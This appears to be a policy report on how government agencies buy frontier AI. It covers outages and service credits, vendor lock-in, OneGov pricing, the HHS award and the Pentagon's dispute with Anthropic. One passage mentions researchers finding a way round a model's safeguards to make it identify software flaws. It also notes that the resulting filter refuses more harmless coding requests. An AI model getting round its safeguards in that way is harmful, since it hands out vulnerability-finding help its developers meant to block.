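Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude for Government was available for 99.92 per cent of the 90 days to 10 June, compared with 99.17 per cent for the ordinary API. During that period, a 78-minute outage on 28 April affected Claude for Government, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). If the outage stopped the government version completely, its availability for April was at most 99.82 per cent. It would then have met a 99.9 per cent target over the 90 days but missed it for April.

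The three-minute figure is also right only if work moves to the second chain instantly. If the first chain fails four times a month and staff take ten minutes to switch each time, the agency loses 40 minutes, almost all the monthly downtime that a 99.9 per cent target allows.

### Failures that cross layers

Independence matters most between a main service and its backup. If both fail together, the agency has no service, whereas two layers of a single chain failing together cause no more downtime than one failing alone. A shared cause that stopped both chains for one hour a year would add five minutes a month to the three-minute figure, nearly tripling it.

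Several recent failures had such shared causes. Microsoft divides each larger cloud region into three zones, with separate power and cooling, so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the others. On 29 May 2026, lightning cut grid power to data centres in all three zones of its West US 2 region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the backup generators worked, but parts of the cooling system in more than one zone shut off and stayed off, and machines shut down to avoid overheating. Engineers restored cooling in about an hour and a half, but then had to check the storage systems by hand before customers could use them again. The quarterly generator test in the specimen responsibility table might well have missed this fault. A better test would cut grid power and run the whole site, including cooling, for several hours.

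A software fault can affect a wider area than a storm. On 24 April, a faulty component in one zone of Microsoft's East US region stopped customers from adding or changing resources, and the problem spread to the other two zones as demand shifted. On 12 June 2025, Google sent a bad update to the system that enforces its customers' quotas. Nordic APIs reports that 76 services failed worldwide for three hours, although Google's computing, storage and networks were working. An agency with its backup in another Google region could have lost both its main system and its backup.

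Some dependencies are hard to find before a failure. Nordic APIs describes how the software company Atlassian ran its products in several cloud regions but was still affected by a regional outage, because its services relied on calls between regions. A public agency could easily make the same mistake by hosting two models with different cloud companies but having staff sign in to both through one login service.

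A failure can also overload the services that are still running. Hours after the lightning, a separate fault hit Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in several regions. Engineers fixed it, but another Microsoft service kept retrying its failed requests and overloaded the system again. Customers may overload a backup vendor in a similar way. If Claude stops during office hours, thousands of organisations may switch to OpenAI within minutes, so the benefits office's backup would be busiest when the office needed it.

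Two services can fail on the same day for separate reasons. On 13 November 2026, Claude had two outages, one of which prevented users from signing in, and Microsoft 365 had a global outage. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reported that the Microsoft outage broke Claude's links to email and calendars, but that Anthropic did not blame it for the wider problems. Such coincidences become more likely as outages become more common. Across four large AI apps, days with an unusual surge in user complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, 39 of them Claude's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. These figures are based on complaints and don't measure hours of downtime.

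### Which contract covered the loss

Under the published standard terms, customers would have received little compensation for most of these failures. The table assumes a 30-day month and, for availability, that every request failed throughout the outage. Agencies with negotiated contracts may have had better terms.

| Failure | Length | Availability that month | Who owes a credit under standard terms |
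|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | 3 hours | 99.58% | Nobody, since this is within Google's current Gemini target |
| Claude, 28 April 2026 | 78 minutes | 99.82% | Nobody, since Anthropic promises only best efforts |
| Azure West US 2, 29 May 2026 | Up to 22 hours | 96.9% | Microsoft, unless the storm counts as a natural disaster |
| Azure OpenAI, 29 May 2026 | 7.4 hours | 98.97% | Microsoft, if more than about a tenth of requests failed |
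| Claude, 13 November 2026 | 4.5 hours in two outages | 99.4% | Nobody, on Anthropic's standard tier |

Microsoft could argue that lightning caused the West US 2 failure, while a customer could reply that the generators had dealt with the lightning and that Microsoft's own cooling then failed. It is harder to dispute that the Iranian attacks that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 were outside Amazon's control. AWS excludes force majeure, meaning extraordinary events outside its control, so its customers would have had no claim to a Bedrock credit.

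A prime contractor that had promised 99.9 per cent without exclusions would have owed the agency compensation for every row, but could have recovered money from a supplier for at most two. A contractor can avoid this shortfall by copying its suppliers' exclusions into the agency's contract. An agency that wants one company to answer for the whole service should therefore check the contract's exclusions before considering the percentage it promises.

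### The June 2026 interruption

An export control directive, not a technical fault, caused the longest interruption. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that at 5.21 pm on 12 June the company received the directive, which barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at once, so it cut off access for everyone.

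The legal controls lasted 18 days, as reported, until the government lifted them on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed their end. Most users waited slightly longer for access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned to the company's own services on 1 July and was to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

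An ordinary availability target would hardly have reflected the loss of Fable 5. As of 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46 per cent availability for its API over the previous 90 days. Fable 5 had been missing for 18 of those days, so its own availability could have been no higher than 80 per cent. AWS calculates Bedrock's availability only for models that are available on Bedrock, so the calculation seems to exclude a model that is no longer offered there.

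The model that returned was also slightly different. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique and warned that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. When service returned in July, an agency that used Fable 5 to maintain its software would have had more requests refused, but its availability figures would not have reflected this.

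A contract can deal with both problems by defining availability in terms of tested models: *The service is available only while staff can use the named model, or another model that has passed the agency's test.* In June, this clause would have rewarded a contractor for keeping Claude Opus 4.8 ready, because the directive didn't affect Anthropic's older models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check which model their systems call and what happens if that model becomes unavailable. Companies whose systems automatically adopt the latest model were the most exposed. An agency that spent 30 days testing each new model would not yet have moved to Fable 5 when the directive arrived.

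When the government causes the interruption, the vendor is usually excused. The standard terms for federal commercial purchases have long released a contractor from default if a government act prevents it from performing, and Microsoft excludes "government action" from its service levels. The vendor loses its sales for those days, and the agency bears the cost of its own disrupted work. An agency that pays by use isn't charged for a model it can't reach, but one that pays a fixed subscription may still be billed unless the contract provides for a refund.

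No term in the benefits office's contract could have stopped the Commerce Department from acting. But the office and the vendor could have agreed in advance that the vendor would stop charging, keep an older model ready, and help staff move their work. These terms cost the vendor little, and neither side has to admit fault to use them.

A second vendor may not fully remove this risk either. divergentcompute notes in *Swappable*, a newsletter for investors, that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners while the Anthropic controls were still in force. The government was therefore restricting the newest models of two leading American developers for about five days. Older models from both remained in use, so a tested older model is a better defence than a second vendor's latest one.

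### Why service credits are weak

Under some standard terms, a $1 order would not earn even the ten-cent credit. AWS pays a credit only if it exceeds one dollar, so an agency that paid $1 would get nothing even if Bedrock failed for the whole month. Microsoft gives no credits for services it provides for free.

Larger contracts produce larger credits, but these may still not cover the customer's losses. Suppose the benefits office pays $100,000 a month and its service is down for 5.7 hours, a quarter of that during working hours. It has 1,000 caseworkers, who cost $50 an hour each and get half as much done without the model. The office loses about $36,000 of work, and a 10 per cent credit returns $10,000. If the outage came on the last day of enrolment, the loss would be much greater but the credit would be the same.

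To get a credit, the agency also has to notice the failure and prove it. AWS requires a claim by the end of the second billing month after the incident, with the request logs and the dates, times and availability for every five-minute period with a failure. If an agency buys Google's service through a reseller, Google owes the credit to the reseller, and the agency gets only what its contract with the reseller provides.

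Microsoft offers a larger maximum refund for its contact-centre software than for its AI models, according to terms the British government publishes on its marketplace for public buyers. If the contact-centre software's availability falls below 99.99 per cent, the customer gets 5 per cent back, and below 95 per cent it gets a full refund. For AI models, credits begin below 99.9 per cent and stop at 25 per cent. A council whose phones and AI model both failed for a month could reclaim everything it had paid for the phones but only a quarter of what it had paid for the model. The phone terms are probably better because the technology is older, and a public buyer could ask for similar terms for AI models.

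### Stronger remedies

Reserved capacity protects against overload. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes how customers can reserve capacity on Bedrock for one or three months at a fixed price, with any usage above the reservation going to the ordinary tier. AWS extended this option to two Claude models in January, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). But the reserved tier's target for model responses is only 99.5 per cent.

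OpenAI publishes prices for reserved capacity. For GPT-5.5, an older model, a unit of 50,000 tokens a minute costs $750 a day. If each question counted as 1,000 tokens, the benefits office would need 20 units to handle its normal 1,000 questions a minute, which would cost $450,000 a month. The same capacity on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini would cost $60,000 a month. At the higher price, the office might prefer to reserve capacity only for urgent cases and let the rest wait.

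Priority access costs less up front, because the customer pays a premium for each request instead of a monthly reservation, but it is also less certain. OpenAI may move fast-mode requests to its standard service if performance is poor and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. Both are likely in the first hour of an enrolment rush. Priority also loses its value if most other customers have bought it.

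Step-in rights let the buyer, or a company it appoints, take over a failing service and run it until the contractor recovers. They suit a bus depot or a power network better than a frontier model, because the agency would need the developer's weights and engineers as well as the building. They could be more useful against an integrator. If the integrator collapsed, the agency could take over its accounts with the cloud host and developer, provided both had agreed beforehand.

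A tested reserve on separate layers protects against the widest range of failures, and it also helps against a government order that doesn't cover the reserve. The test should include the login service and network, since two vendors are most likely to share these. The benefits office could switch off its main login for a morning and see whether caseworkers can still reach the reserve. If they can't, the office has paid for a second model but still has only the 2.2-hour arrangement.

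### Whether a solvent guarantor is enough

A guarantor with enough money can promise a service level for infrastructure it doesn't run, just as an insurer covers houses it didn't build. Suppose an integrator promises the benefits office 99.9 per cent availability on the four-layer chain and agrees to pay $10,000 for each hour of failure beyond that. It should expect about five such hours a month, so it will add at least $50,000 to its monthly price or spend less than that on preventing the failures. If a reserve on separate layers costs $30,000 a month, the integrator will buy one even if the office doesn't require it.

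If the same integrator instead owes only a 10 per cent credit on a monthly bill of $100,000, the reserve would save it at most $10,000 in an ordinary month and still cost $30,000, so it will do without the reserve and pay the credit. Most current terms resemble this case, and few vendors are likely to accept the hourly penalty from a customer that has no other supplier.

Even a large penalty gives limited protection. A small reseller may risk a long outage, knowing that it would go bankrupt before paying in full. The usual exclusions for war, disaster and government action also mean that no penalty is due for the longest interruptions, when a reserve matters most. And compensation paid to the office next quarter doesn't help claimants who need a decision this week.

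A solvent guarantor and a meaningful penalty are enough for work that can wait, such as summarising old files, and the agency needn't know whose data centre the contractor uses. For urgent work, the contract has to assign responsibility for at least part of the infrastructure. It should identify every layer that the main service and its reserve share, name the company that will restore each one, and require both sides to practise switching to the reserve. The agency can leave the rest of the design to the contractor.

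## How hard it is for an agency to leave its AI vendor

An agency that has tested a backup model can switch to it for a few hours. To leave its main vendor permanently, the agency also has to move its files and written instructions, rebuild connections to other systems, get new security approvals and retrain its staff. Some of these steps take an afternoon, but others may take a year.

### Five ties to a vendor

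| What ties the agency | What it can take | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Documents, chats and the model's answers | Search indexes built with the old vendor's model |
| Prompts and workflows | The text of its instructions | Adjusting and testing them on the new model, and rebuilding AI agents |
| Staff habits | General skill in using AI | Training on a different product |
| Security approvals | Some of its own risk assessments | Approval of the new service at the same level |
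| Integrator products | Usually only its data | Replacing the model inside the product, which only the integrator can do, or replacing the product |

Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, argued in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network that an agency can own its data without being able to use it. Raw text moves easily between platforms, but fine-tuned models (ones the vendor has trained further for the agency), embeddings and custom agents do not. He compares them to car parts that fit only one chassis.

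An agency that changes vendors can replace its embeddings more easily than a fine-tuned model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, which a search tool uses to find related passages. Another company's model produces different numbers, so it can't use the old embeddings. But an agency that has kept the original documents can run them through the new model to get a new set, which mainly takes computing time. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a model the vendor owns, and the adjustments don't work without that model. The agency can reuse its training examples on another model, but then has to test the result from the beginning.

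AI platforms have some interoperability in how they connect to outside tools and data, so Garland's claim that they have none is too strong. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for these connections, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A benefits office that used the protocol to connect a model to its case files could probably keep much of that connection after switching vendors, but it would still have to check whether the new model used the files properly.

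Garland expects staff members' attachment to an AI product to become a hidden source of lock-in, because companies tune their products to please users. Nobody has measured this effect in a government office, but an agency can at least measure how long its staff take to learn a new product.

### What an incumbent can charge

As in the earlier example of the $10 million service, an existing vendor can charge up to a rival's price plus the buyer's cost of switching. Suppose a rival charges *p* a year, switching costs *s* once, and the new contract lasts *T* years. The agency saves nothing by leaving as long as the incumbent charges no more than:

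p + s/T

If the rival's model is also better, by an amount worth *v* a year to the agency, the limit falls to p + s/T − v. Frontier models often overtake one another, so *v* may be large and may change sign before the contract ends.

Suppose the benefits office needs a service for four years. One vendor offers a fixed price of $1.2 million a year. Another offers the first year for $1 and will set a price for the remaining three years when the first year ends. The office takes the second offer, and by the end of the first year it has built its work around that vendor's model. The first vendor's price is still available.

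| Choice | First year | Each later year, at most | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| $1 first year, switching costs $300,000 | $1 | $1.3 million | $3.9 million |
| $1 first year, switching costs $1.8 million | $1 | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |

The $1 offer for the first year is more expensive overall if leaving the vendor costs more than the office saved that year. The fixed price is worth paying only because it binds the vendor for all four years. If the vendor charged full price in the first year without committing to later prices, it could still raise them, and the office would have gained nothing by turning down the $1 offer.

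A rival can weaken the incumbent's position by paying part of the cost of switching. The Transportation Department chose Google's office software under a five-year contract worth $89 million. Executives at Google and the reseller Carahsoft said discounts had made the contract possible, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. GSA reported that the first users moved in about 22 days, with 50,000 more to follow.

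A government-wide price also helps, because a vendor that has to offer every agency the same rate can't raise the price for the most dependent agency without also discouraging new customers.

### From $1 offers to metered prices

Through GSA's OneGov programme in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered ChatGPT and Claude to federal agencies for $1 per agency, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. Most accounts give the Claude price per agency, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it per user.

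These offers covered the vendors' own applications and, according to Garland, generally did not include APIs. With an API, an agency can build one chat window and change the model behind it, so staff get used to the agency's product rather than the vendor's.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, filed protests with GAO, which hears complaints about federal awards. He argued that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". He had a commercial interest because he founded Ask Sage, which sells government users access to many developers' models. GAO dismissed the protests in December because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether the deals created lock-in.

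By May 2026, GSA had counted 3.4 million government users with access to AI through OneGov, across more than 120 agency orders. Garland points out that this is somewhat more than the estimated federal workforce. Some people probably had access to several products and were counted more than once, which would make them less dependent on any one vendor.

Garland warns that $1 deals could end like the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract for Microsoft software, which costs $930 million a year. He also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing infrastructure. Rivals' prices and the cost of switching still limit what a vendor can charge, however much revenue it needs. But if every vendor has similar data centre costs, rivals' prices will rise too, and an agency will pay more whether or not it is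 locked in.

The opening offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI replaced its offer with a 50 per cent discount on metered use until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. It charges no platform fee, requires no minimum spend and has waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month. On 27 October it agreed to a 40 per cent discount on metered use, also with no minimum, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Anthropic says its discount includes the API.

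Google kept its low price instead. It first extended the offer to 15 November. The offer expired that day, and two days later a website update extended it again, to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Agencies using Gemini therefore still don't know what it will cost them from March.

Metered pricing makes it easier for an agency to leave its vendor. An agency with no minimum spend can send half its questions to another vendor without paying twice, and can stop using the first one at any time. But its bill is harder to predict. Wilkinson quotes Forrester analyst Tracy Woo, who warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

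A percentage discount also gives limited protection against a price rise. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* says the OpenAI agreement should provide more than two years of stable prices, but the published accounts mention no ceiling on the list price. If OpenAI doubled that price, an agency with a 50 per cent discount would also pay twice as much.

### When agencies had to stop using Claude

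The best evidence on switching vendors comes from an order President Trump gave on 27 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. A federal judge later blocked the order.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given Claude to all its staff two months earlier. Its deputy chief AI officer told them by email that the department was disabling Claude but would preserve their history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, used Claude in its chatbot, Elsa, and began moving Elsa to Gemini.

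David Timm, a government-contracts lawyer, told FedScoop that HHS had been "able to muddle through", presumably with other models. That is an outsider's inference. The episode shows that HHS could operate without Claude, but the agency has not published figures on how much time its staff lost or whether their work got worse.

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude so quickly. Defense Secretary Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition", Mondaq reported. Poulson writes that Claude, inside Palantir's Maven targeting system, supported more than 2,000 reported strikes on Iran in 96 hours, beginning in late February. So military users were relying on the model at about the time the president told agencies to drop it. In October, Toh and Mullins found it still unclear whether the department had adequately replaced it.

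Much of the difference probably comes from how the two departments used the model. Amy Gleason, a senior official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, said in November that staff there and at HHS used models in a web browser to compare and analyse documents, but had no AI agents (MeriTalk, *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*). Staff can do that kind of work in another vendor's browser tool. Maven feeds military data to a model and uses the answers in its own displays, so a new model has to work with those connections and pass new tests.

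HHS had other models available, whereas Claude had been the first frontier model on classified networks and for a time the only one. HHS could turn off Claude on its own, but the Pentagon needed Palantir to change the Maven targeting system. A mistake during the changeover would also have mattered far more in targeting than in a memo.

Civil agencies may soon find it harder to switch vendors. On 20 October, Google launched a platform for government work with connections to agencies' existing systems and ready-made instructions for particular tasks. HHS was among its first users, according to MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026). An agency that uses such a platform doesn't have to build these connections and instructions itself, but it will have to replace them if it leaves.

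### The HHS award of October 2026

That same month, HHS announced that it would buy Claude from Anthropic without a competition. In its notice, HHS called the purchase a "limited continuity of services award" for chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls. HHS's main reason, quoted in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, was that "the capability is specific to one provider" because Claude is Anthropic's own model family.

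A few days later, an HHS spokesperson described the award as a six-month bridge contract, needed because the $1 offer was about to end. The department planned to have a long-term arrangement in place before the contract expired. It intends to hold a competition for a blanket purchase agreement, which would let it order from any of several winning vendors. FedScoop could not establish whether that competition had begun.

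Tillipman called HHS's reasoning circular. Only Anthropic can sell Claude, but HHS had described ordinary chatbot functions without explaining why another model couldn't perform them. She also read the notice as an admission of dependence. She thought HHS weakened its case when it added that this was a bridge contract, because the end date of the $1 offer was public and Anthropic had already extended it once.

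Timm doubted the continuity argument, since HHS had already gone without Claude after the February order. He thought a rival would have some basis to protest, though OpenAI and Google might not bother if they were already selling to HHS. An agency that buys from every major vendor may therefore face fewer protests when it awards one of them a contract without competition.

HHS made the award under a streamlined procedure for purchases of up to $350,000 but did not publish the price. It would have had to write a formal justification for a larger award. If HHS paid $15 per user per month, the fee OpenAI has now waived, $350,000 would cover fewer than 4,000 people for six months, before any charge for usage. HHS had given Claude to its whole workforce, so either few people used it, Anthropic charged very little, or the award was too large for the procedure. Timm said it was unclear whether HHS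 had used the right procedure.

HHS has a better argument if the price was within the limit for small purchases. The only test under the traditional federal rule for those purchases is whether just one source is reasonably available, and the rule lists the need for a particular brand as an example. But if naming a brand is enough, an agency could renew any AI product indefinitely in small amounts by describing its need by brand name.

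GAO had recently ruled on another bridge award within HHS. In *DLH, LLC* (2026), a company objected when the National Institutes of Health gave a rival a $3.6 million order for computer support without competition. GAO allowed the order because the need was urgent. It repeated that an agency may not rely on urgency caused by its own poor planning, but found that protests against two earlier competitive awards had mainly caused the delay. HHS had no comparable reason for delay in the case of Claude, but it also did not use urgency as the legal justification for that award. The ruling therefore supports criticism of HHS's planning more than of the award itself.

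HHS chose to stay with Anthropic, though switching appears to have required little technical work. Its officials could sign a short contract in days or run a competition for months, and staff would have lost a product they had started using again. For a small award, the administrative work of a competition may keep an agency with its vendor even when the technology is easy to replace.

### The exit rules in the GSA clause

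Federal guidance for civil agencies already includes advice to plan for leaving a vendor, and the GSA clause turns some of that advice into contract terms. The contractor must help the agency export and migrate government data in open or standard machine-readable formats. It must also provide suitable interfaces and avoid restrictions that materially hinder a move, according to Legal 500.

When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and any custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, embeddings, indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer tells it in writing to keep them. This protects secrets, but an agency that forgets to give that instruction could lose its fine-tuned model before the replacement works. An agency should therefore make deletion depend on a successful test of the new service, not on the date the old contract ends.

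The export right is also limited because GSA excluded logs and metadata from the definition of the model's outputs, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. The benefits office could export its letters but might have no right under the clause to the record of which model version drafted each one. It would need that record if a claimant appealed a year later.

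Since contractors keep the technology they developed beforehand, an integrator that adapted its standard letter-writing workflow for the office could keep the workflow too.

On the benefits office's $1.2 million order, the 25 per cent cap on decommissioning costs after a termination for cause is $300,000. That would cover the whole cost of switching in the cheaper example above and a sixth of it in the more expensive one, but only if retraining and testing count as decommissioning costs, which is doubtful. On a $1 order, the cap is 25 cents. An agency that leaves because it has found a better model is not terminating for cause, so it should expect to pay for the move itself.

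Many agencies don't yet have these rights. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts. In mid-November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described the clause's addition to GSA's main catalogue as planned. A contract that HHS awarded directly would probably lack these rights unless HHS added equivalent terms.

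### The EU Data Act's switching rules

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, has given customers of cloud and similar online services, including public bodies, a right to switch providers. The Act probably covers a frontier model sold as an online service, although lawmakers mainly had cloud computing in mind.

A vendor can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, while keeping the service running. If meeting the 30-day deadline is technically impossible, the vendor must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. An ordinary move should therefore take about three months, half as long as the HHS bridge contract.

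Until 12 January 2027, vendors may charge only their own costs for the move, and after that they may not charge for it at all. They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. On this point, an American agency that pays for metered use with no minimum may be better off than a European ministry with a three-year subscription.

The Act requires more of companies that sell basic infrastructure than of those that sell software. A company that rents out servers must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results from its new service. A software company has to provide open interfaces and export the customer's data, but it doesn't have to make a rival's product work equally well. No vendor has to hand over anything protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which would include a closed model's weights.

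Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from several of these duties, including the ban on switching charges. A ministry that asks for its own version of a model may therefore lose some of its protection, even though the custom features make the service harder to replace.

### Rehearsing a move

An agency can estimate the cost of leaving by moving a small part of its work. Suppose the benefits office sets up four of its forty kinds of letter on another vendor's model. For each kind, staff spend 30 hours adjusting the instructions and 25 hours marking a 300-question test. At that rate, all forty would take 2,200 hours, or $110,000 at $50 an hour. Four hours of training for each of 1,000 caseworkers would add $200,000.

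The $310,000 total is close to the lower switching cost in the pricing example, so the office could reasonably accept a nearly free first year. It would also know roughly how much extra the incumbent could charge at renewal. If the office later let AI agents update case records, it should repeat the rehearsal, because the total might be several times higher. The rehearsal also helps the office find missing export functions while the vendor is still trying to win the renewal.

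None of these remedies lets an agency take a closed model with it or makes another model behave the same way. For example, the old model may have learned from fine-tuning to phrase refusals gently, a requirement the agency may never have written down. The new service needs its own security approval, and on a classified network it also needs engineers with clearances. If the model sits inside an integrator's product, the agency may still have to wait for the integrator after exporting its data.

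Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. An agency that has fine-tuned one can keep the weights and run them with another host if its contract allows it. According to ExecutiveGov, Sterling Thomas of GAO has suggested such models as a cheaper option for agencies, although foreign developers build many of them, which restricts their federal use. The agency would still need an approved host with enough chips, and people who could maintain the model after its developer moved on to a newer one.

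## What happens when the government and the vendor disagree

An agency that decides to leave its vendor can at least choose the date. It has much less control if the two disagree about what the contract allows, or if one wants new terms and the other refuses.

### What each side can do

Suppose the benefits office tells its vendor to loosen a filter that blocks ordinary questions about disability, and the vendor replies that the contract doesn't require the change. Under many FAR contracts, the office could order the change anyway, and the vendor would have to make it but could claim the extra cost. The office's own contracting officer decides the claim first, and the vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

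In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the lawyer Roland Trope explains that a contractor must normally keep working until a dispute ends, even if it thinks the government broke the contract first. If it stops, it has probably broken the contract itself. Google faced this problem when more than 3,000 of its employees asked it to cancel its work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Stopping would also have damaged its performance record, which officials consult before awarding new contracts. Google kept working and did not seek a follow-on contract.

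The government has less power when it buys a commercial product, as it usually does with frontier AI. The standard federal terms for such purchases have long required both sides to agree to a change in writing, so the office couldn't order a looser filter unless the contract already provided for one. It could still end the contract for its own convenience. It would then pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the vendor's expected profit.

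OT agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, the law that sets the usual procedure for claims. According to Tillipman, the parties may copy that procedure into their agreement but don't have to. If the agreement sets no procedure, it may be unclear whether the vendor has to keep working during a dispute or where it can take a claim.

| Who acts | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
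| Government | Order a change | Under the standard commercial terms, the vendor must agree |
| Government | End the contract for convenience | It needs a replacement |
| Government | Exclude the vendor as a security risk | It must make a written finding, which a court can review |
| Vendor | Claim money | Payment comes months or years after the disputed use |
| Vendor | Withdraw the service | The contract may oblige it to keep working |
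| Vendor | Restrict the service with filters or updates | It may break the contract, and the government may treat the restriction as a security risk |
| Vendor | Sue over unlawful government action | Courts often defer to the government on national security |

Withdrawal is also a poor way to enforce a limit on use, because it comes after the government has used the model in the way the vendor objects to. A vendor the government can't replace may not be free to withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

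### From failed talks to two designations

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mostly about future terms, so the usual remedies for breach of contract were of little use to either side. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not give up its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, exchanged draft wording by email from early December to 4 March.

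The government and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a ban. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a blog post about the case, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, said under oath that the company never wanted to approve operations and had offered wording that disclaimed any veto over lawful decisions. Both accounts may be true. Anthropic could have disclaimed a general veto and still expected a call before any exception, which might have seemed like a veto to an officer waiting for an answer.

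On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later observed that using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

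Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations, dated 3 March, were made under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

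Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that Congress sends challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Defense supply-chain law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
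| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where it applies | The Defense Department's national security systems | Information technology bought by any federal agency |
| What officials must do first | Find in writing that exclusion is necessary and nothing milder is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Make the same written finding, and let the supplier respond beforehand unless the matter is urgent |
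| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still have won by proving it would have done the same without that motive.

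Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael dated his four-page memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led to the same decision. Lin replied that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, but accepting the contract term would not have removed that fear.

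Lin also held that the law on defence supply chains covers hidden sabotage, not an open refusal of contract terms. She also found procedural faults. The law required Hegseth to discuss milder measures in his letters to congressional committees, but the six identical letters he sent discussed none. The department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

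Lin set aside Hegseth's order and the designation, and granted a permanent injunction. But she left the department free to lawfully end its dealings with Anthropic and hire another vendor. Her ruling therefore protects a vendor from unlawful punishment but doesn't help it keep a contract or its safety terms.

### Why the appeals court reached a different result

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

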